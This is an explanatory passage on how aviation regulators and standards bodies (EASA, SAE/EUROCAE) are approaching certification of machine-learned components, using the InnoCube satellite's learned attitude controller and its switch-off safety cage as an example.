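Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for learned components. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI.

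The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are working on a joint guideline for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented at a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting in August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate analysis of what the guideline lacks for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027.

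According to Aviación al Día, EASA's proposal mainly covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which are far broader subjects than a test for one type of controller. A general requirement to compare learned components with a known rule in limiting conditions would be hard to write, because many components, such as image recognisers, have no such rule. A flight controller's developer could still submit the comparison as evidence, but it would cover only a small part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the developer intends the component to work. The developer would need certificates, searches or a verified fallback for the rest.

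The InnoCube satellite team flew its learned controller in 2025 using simpler checks, without formal verification. The team trained the controller on varied simulations, compared it with the PD rule in orbit, and included a safety cage that can switch the network off.

Switching off is a reasonable response for a satellite that turns slowly and doesn't need to point precisely at every moment. A pole balanced on a cart would fall if its controller were switched off, so its monitor would need a second controller with a known region of attraction. For InnoCube, it would take little extra work to check whether the network's gain near its target stabilises all three axes.
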